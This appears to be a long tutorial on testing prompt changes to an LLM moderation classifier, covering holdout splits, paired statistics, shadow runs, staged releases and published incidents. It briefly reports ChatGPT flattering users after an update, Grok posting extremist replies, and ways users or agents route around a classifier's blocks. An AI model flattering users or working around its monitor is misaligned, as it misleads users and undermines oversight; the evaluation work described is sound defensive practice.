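Suppose the gardening forum's classifier keeps flagging members who suggest a seller when someone asks for one. To stop this, the owner adds one sentence to the policy prompt: "Replies to another member's question are safe." With the new prompt, the classifier correctly labels all the replies behind the recent complaints. This is weak evidence that the prompt improved, because the owner wrote the sentence to fix those complaints, and it also covers replies that nobody complained about. A fair test compares the old and new prompts on labelled cases that the owner didn't use when writing the new sentence.

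### The procedure

1. Settle the policy and label the cases before anyone runs the new prompt on them.
2. Divide the cases into three sets. The prompt's author may study the development set freely. The regression set contains past failures. The holdout stays unseen until the final test.
3. Write down which losses are acceptable, how many runs to make and which comparison will decide the matter.
4. Edit the prompt using the development set, then freeze it.
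5. Run both prompts several times on the same cases, with the same model version and settings, over the same few days.
6. Count the errors that the new prompt fixes and introduces, separately for violations, harmless cases and each sensitive category. Read the cases whose verdict changed.
7. Adopt the prompt or reject it. If anyone edits it in response to the holdout results, the next version needs a new holdout.

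Cases are labelled before the prompts are tested because later corrections tend to favour one prompt. If people recheck labels only where the new prompt seems wrong, they will find the label mistakes that lower its score but miss those that raise it. Anyone rechecking a label shouldn't know which prompt gave which verdict.

Park and colleagues followed most of these steps with their classifier for messages to coding agents. They wrote the policy using 421 development messages and revised it on 435 more, stopping once the share of sensitive messages the classifier caught had improved by less than 1% in two consecutive rounds. They then froze the policy and ran the final tests in a single session, with two conditions for success set in advance. The classifier had to catch significantly more than 90% of sensitive messages, and the 95% interval for its false-positive rate had to stay below 5%.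 It met both conditions, with an upper limit of 4.8% on the second. These limits are absolute, and a team replacing a working prompt also needs limits on how much worse the new prompt may perform than the old one.

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In an example where cases range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs per case cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since that changes the model's behaviour. The test should use the same temperature as the live classifier.

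Five runs on one post don't count as five posts, so the analyst should average the runs for each case before comparing prompts. If the live classifier runs only once per post, a majority vote over the runs would be misleading because it hides errors that members would experience.

### The cases to collect

| Kind of case | Example on the forum | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary pairs | The same offer of pear trees, requested and unrequested | Whether the verdict depends on the fact that decides the label |
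| Hard negatives | A customer's tip about a nursery | False alarms that an overall average would hide |
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of last month's posts | How often members would face a false alarm |
| Old failures | An advertisement phrased as a compliment | Whether a past error has returned |
| Languages | Posts in Polish or Welsh | Whether the rule works outside the prompt's own language |
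| User groups | Posts by newcomers or in dialect | Whether one group bears most of the errors |

Most errors occur in boundary cases, but evidence from model updates suggests that testing only those cases would miss some new errors. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, kept four prompts for detecting toxic comments fixed and changed the OpenAI model that ran them. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, with no apparent uncertainty. A prompt edit leaves the model unchanged and may cause fewer such errors, but only tests on ordinary posts can reveal them.

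*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, frozen set of core cases and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the prompt or the model changes, to catch old errors that recur.

This regression set can't show that a new prompt is better, because its cases are a biased sample. If the current prompt gets all of them wrong, a new prompt can't do worse, and even the unchanged prompt would get some right on a second run because verdicts vary by chance. If earlier edits have already fixed all of them, a new prompt can't do better. It should therefore be left out of the main comparison.

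Teams need to deliberately collect test cases in languages that are rare in their data. In the data that Park and colleagues built, 3% of messages were in Japanese and 3% in Chinese, so a final test of 927 would include only about 28 of each. With that few cases, a team could notice a complete failure in Japanese but not a moderate one. Some errors were specific to a language, such as the three of the 17 false alarms that came from Korean words that sound like confidentiality markers but meant something else. The policy mentioned only Korean markers by name.

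### Keeping test cases out of the prompt

Any case used as an example in the prompt must be removed from the test sets, because the prompt now contains its answer. Near-duplicates must be removed too. If the prompt includes "I sell pear trees, £12 each", a test post that reads "I sell plum trees, £15 each" mostly measures whether the classifier can match similar sentences. If the example was a case the classifier previously got wrong, the regression set can keep a version with different goods and phrasing.

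Near-duplicates are easy to overlook in generated data. Sharma and colleagues made 6,000 phishing emails to train a small classifier and 500 to test it. They used different random seeds, but 273 of the 500 test emails still appeared word for word in the training data, and 493 matched a training email when digits were ignored. The researchers removed 3,930 training emails to separate the two sets.

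The safest way to split generated cases is by template or scenario, so that all versions of a case go into the same set. For real posts, a program can look for long runs of shared words, ignoring capitals and numbers. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, searched 19 prompts for eight-word sequences that also appeared in their data. Three prompts contained matches, all of which were a stock mathematical phrase or answer templates. A search like this can't detect paraphrases, so a person should also read the test posts that most resemble the prompt's examples.

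Mitra and Mahmud also measured how much a leak can inflate a score. Their system had one language model revise the prompt that another used to classify legal statements as hearsay. Accuracy on 64 test cases rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when they kept those cases out of the revision process, and to 95.3% when they used them as feedback for the revisions.

Even a clean split may not show how a prompt handles unfamiliar cases. *TextReg* (2026) explains that an optimised prompt can collect narrow instructions that suit one source of data. It may then do well on unseen cases from that source but poorly on harder or slightly different ones. A holdout of newer posts, or posts from another part of the forum, is a tougher test than a random sample of the old collection.

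### Comparing the prompts case by case

Suppose the owner runs both prompts on the same 1,000 posts. The old prompt gets 900 right and the new one 915. An ordinary test for comparing two percentages treats these as results from separate samples of posts and gives a p-value of about 0.25. This means that if the prompts were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 25% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

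But both prompts classified the same posts, and on most of them they were both right or both wrong. Those posts give no information about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the posts on which exactly one prompt was right. If b is the number of errors fixed and c the number introduced, then

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

Here the new prompt fixes 30 errors and introduces 15, so χ² is (30 − 15)² ÷ 45, or 5.0, and the p-value is about 0.025. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 45 changed results would be as likely to be a fix as a new error, so a split of 30 to 15 would be about as unusual as 30 heads in 45 coin tosses.

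The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation using coin-toss probabilities gives 0.036. The difference can matter near the usual cut-off of 0.05. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions where the approximate p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054. Analysts commonly use the exact version when fewer than 25 results have changed.

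Pairing also reduces the number of cases that need labels. Across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many cases as an unpaired one. The reduction should be larger for two versions of one prompt if they disagree less often than two different models do.

The smallest gain that a test can reliably detect depends on how often the prompts disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the usual formula for an 80% chance of detection:

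smallest detectable gain = 2.8 × √(share of cases with a changed result ÷ number of cases).

If the new prompt changes 4.5% of results on 1,000 posts, the test has about an 80% chance of finding a significant gain when the true improvement is 1.9 percentage points. If the true improvement is 1.5 points, the chance falls to about 61%, and raising it to 80% would require roughly 1,600 posts.

Some results change by chance rather than because of the edit. Rerunning the old prompt and comparing the results shows how many such changes to expect. When Mitra and Mahmud did this on 42 instruction-following tasks, one result changed, while ten changed in another run that used an edited prompt on the same tasks. This check measures only variation between runs, not the effect of phrasing.

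### A significant gain with an unacceptable loss

The forum's policy also bans threats. The table breaks down the 45 changed results by kind of post.

| Kind of post | Posts | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested advertising (violation) | 340 | 4 | 1 |
| Threats against members (violation) | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Requested advertising and customers' tips (safe) | 250 | 24 | 1 |
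| Other harmless posts (safe) | 350 | 2 | 1 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 30 | 15 |

Twelve of the 15 new errors are missed threats. If the old prompt caught 57 of the 60 threats, the new one catches 45, so recall for threats falls from 95% to 75%. Under the new sentence, replies to a question count as safe, and the classifier apparently applied this to threats made in replies. The owner should reject this prompt even though it is significantly more accurate overall. McNemar's test gives every error the same weight, but a missed threat can do far more damage than a wrongly flagged tip.

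Real errors can cluster in the same way. In a collection of GitHub discussions, Ma and colleagues found that 90% of the cases that went from right to wrong were toxic, although only 42.5% of the discussions were. One update lowered average accuracy on these discussions by about 17 percentage points but raised it by about 12 points on a set of general comments, only 4% of which were toxic. A team that tested only on the general comments would have missed the drop. The model may have started to flag less, which would raise accuracy where toxicity is rare and lower it where toxicity is common.

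Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing by slice, which means checking groups of similar cases separately. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for software-repair agents. The test fails if accuracy on any slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. The previous version's score would be too strict a threshold with many small slices, because chance alone lowers the score on some of them.

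Small slices also make significance tests nearly useless. *Qistas* (2026), a procedure for testing models' fairness, reports any slice with fewer than 25 pairs as an "insufficient sample" and runs no test on it. For a category like threats, a person can read every new miss instead. If the classifier misses the same threat on most runs, the owner has a reason to hold the prompt back even without a significance test.

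Separate counts also show whether an edit has only made the classifier stricter or more lenient. In the table, 26 of the 30 fixes removed false alarms, and 13 of the 15 new errors are missed violations, so the new prompt is clearly more lenient. Overall accuracy rose partly because the test contains more harmless posts than violations.

### Why the best-scoring prompt disappoints

People rarely test just one edit, and the best score among several tends to overstate that prompt's accuracy. Suppose the owner tries 20 prompts on 200 posts, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above 90%, or about 94%. On new posts, that prompt will score about 90%, like the others.

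Prompts tested on the same posts tend to make some of the same mistakes, which shrinks this effect. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the best of the 20 would score about 93%. Testing on more posts also shrinks the effect, and with 1,000 posts and independent errors, the best prompt would score just under 92%.

Testing each prompt for significance doesn't remove the problem. If 20 prompts are no better than the old one and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better. Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The smallest of 20 p-values would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025, so the forum's p-value of 0.025 would not be significant if its prompt were the best of 20. The correction has to count every prompt tried, including unreported ones. It is simpler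 to choose the best prompt on the development set, then test only that one on the holdout.

Studies of automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program writes and selects prompts, show how much of a gain carries over to new cases. Mitra and Mahmud's system returned an edited prompt in 17 runs, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and privacy. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the cases used to improve and choose prompts, but by 5.2 points on unseen cases. In three of the 12 runs where accuracy rose on the cases used to improve and choose prompts, it fell on unseen cases.

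One hearsay prompt was optimised from a single sentence into a careful six-step procedure. The gain looked convincing on the 25 cases used for selection, where the score rose from 19 to 24. On 49 unseen cases, however, the new prompt fixed seven errors and introduced six, a net gain of one.

A small selection set can hide a difference between prompts or exaggerate one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied with 16 correct answers out of 24, then differed by more than eight percentage points on 120 new cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also chose a prompt using 24 tasks. The prompt's advantage was still clear on 500 tasks about other topics, but it was smaller than before, which the study attributes to selecting on so few tasks.

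*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse result, with prompts optimised on 30 examples scoring 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original. Lucky selection can't explain the drop, because it makes a useless prompt look good without making it worse than the original. The optimised prompts probably contained instructions that suited the 30 examples but hurt performance on others. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point gap is too large to be noise.

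The gap doesn't always appear. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found similar agreement scores on 150 unseen notes. None of these studies is about safety classifiers, so a content moderation team can't use their figures to predict how much of a gain it would lose on unseen cases.

Trying many prompts is still worthwhile. On one reasoning task, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that generating five variants and adopting the best only if it beat the current prompt on validation cases worked better than always adopting the latest edit. Checking a single variant this way gave no significant benefit, so the gain seems to come from having more chances to find a good prompt. The best prompt may be better than the others, but its score on the cases used to select it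 is too high.

### Cases that come in groups

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Cases made from one template, translations of one post and messages from one conversation usually aren't, because a prompt that fails on one is likely to fail on the rest. A test on 1,000 such cases therefore provides less evidence than a test on 1,000 independent ones.

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, which determines the width of the interval around a score. On a mathematics test with each problem translated into several languages, the same kind of adjustment nearly doubled it.

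The same adjustment could make the forum's result statistically insignificant. If the 1,000 posts came from 100 templates with ten posts each, and the differences between the prompts had a correlation of 0.3 within a template, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The chi-square value would then fall from 5.0 to about 1.4.

Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole groups, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

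1. From the 100 templates, draw 100 at random. Allow the same template to come up more than once.
2. Take every post from the drawn templates and calculate how much recall differs between the prompts.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Beno resampled whole development scenarios and used the same resampled scenarios for both versions of the rules. His holdout contained only 44 scenarios, which helps explain why the interval for the fall in Jev's interruptions was so wide. With very few scenarios, the interval itself becomes unreliable, so adding ten scenarios can help more than adding hundreds of cases from the existing ones.

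### How much recall the new prompt may lose

People who accept a small loss of recall in exchange for far fewer false alarms need evidence that the loss is small. A non-significant difference in recall doesn't show this. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared ways of reducing bias in AI judges on 400 cases, warns that such a result means "no evidence of effect" at that sample size, not that there is no effect.

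Medical researchers face the same problem when they test whether a cheaper drug works nearly as well as an existing one. They set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, before the trial begins. For a classifier, the new prompt passes if the whole 95% interval for the change in recall lies above minus the margin. When the cases are independent, the standard error of that change is

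√[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n,

where n is the number of violations in the test, b the number of misses fixed and c the number introduced.

Suppose the forum's owner had set a margin of 2 percentage points. Among the 400 violations in the table, the new prompt fixed four misses and introduced 13 new ones. Recall fell by 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.3. The prompt fails because the loss could easily be more than 2 points.

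The owner then narrows the new sentence to "Offers to a member who asked for a seller are safe" and tests it on a new holdout, again with 400 violations. The prompt fixes six misses and introduces eight. The p-value is 0.59, and the estimated loss is only half a point. But the interval runs from −2.3 to +1.3, so the prompt still narrowly fails. The test is too small to show whether the new prompt is as good as the old one.

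If the two prompts truly had equal recall and disagreed this often, the owner would need about 700 violations for an 80% chance of passing a 2-point margin, and about 2,700 for a 1-point margin. Even though a smaller margin takes more violations to test, the owner should choose the margin based on how much harm the extra misses would do, before seeing any results. Otherwise the owner could too easily settle on whatever margin the new prompt happens to meet.

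Some categories have too few test cases for any useful margin. With 60 threats in the test, a single new miss lowers recall by 1.7 points. A rule about individual cases works better for these categories, such as not releasing the new prompt if it repeatedly misses any threat that the old one caught. False alarms need a separate margin, measured on ordinary traffic. Without it, a stricter prompt could pass the recall test while flagging far more harmless posts.

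*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. It sets equivalence bounds in advance, with a limit on change in each direction. A test of recall needs only a limit on how far recall can fall, because only a loss matters.

### What a clean result proves

A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still make errors on other cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after a test with no errors, a true error rate above about 3 ÷ n is hard to believe, because it would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

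For recall, n counts only the violations. If a new prompt catches all 60 threats in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of threats, the owner would need to test about 300 threats with no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the test would need about 470 threats.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. It isn't useful for a regression set of old failures, because those cases aren't a random sample of the forum's traffic. It can also be wrong for a holdout that seems random. Park and colleagues' classifier got a perfect score on 217 hidden messages, which would put its error rate below about 1.4%. In the final test, they found an error rate of 3.2%.

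One possible reason is that messages from the same template aren't independent. If the 217 messages came from 50 templates, and the classifier got each template's messages either all right or all wrong, n would be 50 and the bound about 6%.

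## Trying a prompt change on live traffic

Even if the gardening forum owner's new prompt passes every test on labelled cases, it could still do badly on the live forum, where violations are much rarer than in the test set. The test set had 600 harmless posts, so a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5% would add only three false alarms, which the owner could easily attribute to chance. In 100,000 live posts, nearly all of them harmless, the same rise would add almost 500.

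Live posts also differ from the test posts, and members adapt to the classifier. Once it reliably allows offers to people who asked for a seller, an advertiser can open a second account, ask who sells pear trees, and answer from the first. Older posts are unlikely to include this trick, because advertisers had little reason to try it before then.

### Running the new prompt silently

For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests a shadow deployment, in which a model runs alongside the existing process and people record its outputs without acting on them. The forum would keep handling posts based on the old prompt's labels. It would also run the new prompt on the same posts, but only log the results.

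Suppose the owner does this for 100,000 posts, roughly a month of traffic. The old prompt flags 2,000 and the new one flags 1,900. Moderators then label every post that at least one prompt flagged.

| Verdicts | Posts | Violations | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts flag | 1,600 | 1,160 | 440 |
| Only the old prompt flags | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| Only the new prompt flags | 300 | 100 | 200 |
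| Neither prompt flags | 97,700 | Unknown | Unknown |

The new prompt catches 1,260 violations, 5% more than the old prompt's 1,200, and raises 640 false alarms instead of 800. These differences come entirely from the 700 posts on which the prompts disagree. Moderators already review everything the old prompt flags, so the comparison requires them to label 300 extra posts, the ones that only the new prompt flags. Labeling a random sample of 1,000 posts would take more work and would include only about seven of the disagreements.

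Some disagreements come only from variation between runs, so the owner should also run the old prompt a second time, as in the offline tests. If verdicts flipped at the rate seen with Jev, about 0.8%, nearly 800 in 100,000 would change. The forum's verdicts would probably vary less because most posts are far from the line.

Checking only the posts where the two prompts disagree can't uncover violations that both miss. The prompts run on the same model and share most of their text, so they probably miss many of the same posts. If neither catches threats written in Welsh, the new prompt can still do better in the comparison without anyone learning that both miss those threats.

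A silent run also can't show how members react to the new prompt's verdicts, because those verdicts don't affect them. The comparison is even more limited with coding agents, because when the old prompt blocks an action, the agent tries something else. The new prompt then labels the actions that followed the block, not the ones the agent would have taken if it hadn't been blocked.

### Estimating recall from unflagged posts

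To find violations that both prompts miss, someone has to label posts that neither prompt flagged. Labeling a sample of the posts that the old prompt left unflagged also gives an estimate of its recall. Suppose moderators label a random 1,000 of these 98,000 posts and find three violations. That rate of 0.3% implies about 294 missed violations in all. Recall is then 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 294), or about 80%.

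This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three violations. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate among unflagged posts runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%.

| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed, of 98,000 unflagged posts | 61 | 294 | 857 |
| Recall | 95% | 80% | 58% |

The silent run narrows this range a little. It found 100 violations that the old prompt had missed, so the old prompt's recall on these posts can't be above 1,200 ÷ 1,300, or 92%. Labelling more posts also narrows the range, but slowly. If labelling 4,000 posts turned up 12 violations, the interval would still run from about 70% to 89%.

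Wei, Zufall and Jia study this problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) because this EU law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead of literal accuracy. In their simulation, a keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate on 1.7 million comments from news sites but caught only about a third of the toxic ones.

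They aim to estimate the share of violations among unflagged content to within 20% of its true value. With a simple random sample, that takes roughly 96 × (1 − p) ÷ p labels, where p is that share. For their filter, p was 4.1%, which requires about 2,200 labels. For the forum, p is about 0.3%, which requires about 32,000 labels and would take moderators many months.

Stratified sampling reduces the labeling work. A classifier scores the unflagged posts, and the team groups them by score and samples each group separately. In the simulation, the best versions needed about half as many labels as random sampling. If the classifier scores posts poorly, the method is less efficient but the estimate isn't biased, because people label every sampled post and the calculation weights each group by its size.

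For example, suppose 6,000 of the forum's unflagged posts score between 0.1 and 0.5, and they contain 240 of the 294 missed violations. The most efficient plan would use about a third of the labels on these posts, though they make up only 6% of the unflagged posts. Most labels would still go to the 92,000 low-scoring posts, because even a tiny miss rate adds up across that many posts. The owner can't know in advance how many violations each group contains, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group first.

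The forum's 1,200 catches are an exact count because moderators review every flagged post. If they reviewed only some, the number of catches would also be an estimate, and the interval for recall would have to account for uncertainty in both numbers.

### Releasing in stages

If the silent run goes well, the new prompt can start making decisions for a small share of members. The owner should write down the conditions for going back before the release, for the same reason as in the offline tests. Here is what a plan might look like:

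```
RELEASE
Prompt 15 decides for 10% of members, chosen at random.
Prompt 14 runs silently on the same members' posts.

Prompt 14 goes back into use if prompt 15 repeatedly misses a threat that prompt 14 catches, wrongly flags more than 1% of a sample of at least 2,000 harmless posts, or returns an invalid label for more than 0.5% of posts.

EXTEND TO ALL MEMBERS AFTER
moderators have confirmed 100 violations among these members' posts
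and none of the conditions for going back has been met.
```

The old prompt keeps running silently so that moderators can review posts that only it flags. Otherwise, they would rarely find the posts that the new prompt misses. The plan divides members, rather than posts, between the two prompts because an advertiser could otherwise repost the same offer until it reached the more lenient one.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests releasing a change to 5–10% of traffic, monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours, and reverting immediately if the measures get worse. That may be long enough for a large platform. On the forum, 10% of two days' traffic is about 670 posts, perhaps ten of them violations, so recall could fall a long way without anyone noticing. The plan therefore bases the length of the trial on the number of violations.

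OpenAI also suggests comparing policy definitions in live A/B tests, in which different users get different prompts. A silent run is more efficient for comparing verdicts because both prompts label every post. An A/B test is more useful for measuring reactions, such as whether members appeal more often or advertisers change their wording.

Reactions can mislead, though, because complaints are mostly about false alarms, so they favour the more lenient prompt. The share of cases flagged is also easy to misread. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its Claude Code session transcripts included a denial by the auto mode classifier, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is helping. A sudden change in that figure would be a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how many of the denials were correct.

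Going back to the old prompt doesn't undo the decisions the classifier made with the new one. The forum needs a record of which prompt the classifier was using when it removed each post, so that moderators can find and restore posts wrongly removed under the new prompt.

### What developers say went wrong

Several developers have published accounts of changes that caused harm after release. The accounts described here concern chat or coding assistants, not classifiers, so they are better evidence about release procedures than about how a classifier's errors change.

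By xAI's account, two problems with its chatbot Grok came from poor control over who could edit the prompt, not from a failed test. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's visible system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line after they pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. In May, an unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. The edit had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. xAI promised to prevent unreviewed edits, publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

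The July 2025 incident began when an update to other code added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, according to xAI's explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. One was an instruction to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the response, which led Grok to echo extremist posts.

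xAI says that it normally tests Grok's system prompt end to end before release. However, a test of the intended prompt can't catch instructions that other code adds to it. A team should therefore test and log the complete text that reaches the model, not just the prompt file that people edit.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the effects of an ordinary prompt edit. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and most final answers to 100 or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

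Two other changes to Claude Code had caused problems since March. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found this hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, it will also add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which give problems time to appear. An owner who releases one change at a time can more easily tell which one caused a problem.

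OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how a staged release can fail, though it concerns a model update rather than a prompt edit. The April 2025 update led ChatGPT to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Offline tests had generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the users' approval may have partly reflected the flattery.

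OpenAI reduced the harm by editing the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, then spent about a day restoring the old model. A prompt edit can be a fast remedy, but if a classifier's new prompt is causing the problem, going back to the previous prompt is usually safer than rushing out an untested fix.

Users noticed many of these problems themselves because they could see the assistant's bad answers. A classifier's misses are harder to notice, because a member who sees an advertisement on the forum can't tell whether the classifier missed it or a moderator allowed it. The owner therefore needs to check samples of unflagged posts regularly, even when nobody complains.

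### Versions, checks and model changes

The record for each live verdict should include the complete prompt text with a version number, the model version, the threshold and settings such as temperature. Muse and colleagues say a team should rerun its tests after changes to the prompt, model, settings, supporting code, outside tools, or the steps that filter inputs or validate outputs. A shared history also makes edits easier to inspect. When xAI published a later fix to Grok's prompt, the programmer Willison could point to the line that seemed most relevant.

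Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases for the fixed set that a team reruns after every change. Even minor additions need checking. When he appended generic rules to the user prompt in a small experiment, the number of Qwen 2.5 7B answers that met his citation and content requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30.

A set this small can miss minor changes, and so could Sharma and colleagues' drift check. The forum should run the set on a schedule as well as after its own edits, because a hosted model can change without notice.

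If a host offers dated model versions, a team can choose one (called pinning) to prevent an automatic switch to a newer model. Pinning doesn't protect against every change in how the host runs the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an incident in August 2025 in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the interface that customers' software used hadn't changed. With an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a team can keep its own copy of the weights.

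Chishti and colleagues propose that customers set their own conditions for accepting a model update, with separate tests for each kind of risk. If the update fails the tests for any kind of risk, someone reviews it before the customer adopts it. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 coding prompts. Database and login code stayed stable, but results often changed on tasks that required structured output. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, then failed a safety test the next day. The researchers suspect the host made an unannounced change, but some identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so the failure could have been chance. They chose their thresholds by intuition and list setting them properly as an open problem.

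Before changing models, the owner can repeat the silent run with the same prompt on the old and new models. The new model may need a different threshold or different wording, so the owner needs to test the prompt and model together. The owner should start while the host still offers the old model, because the forum can't switch back once the host retires it.
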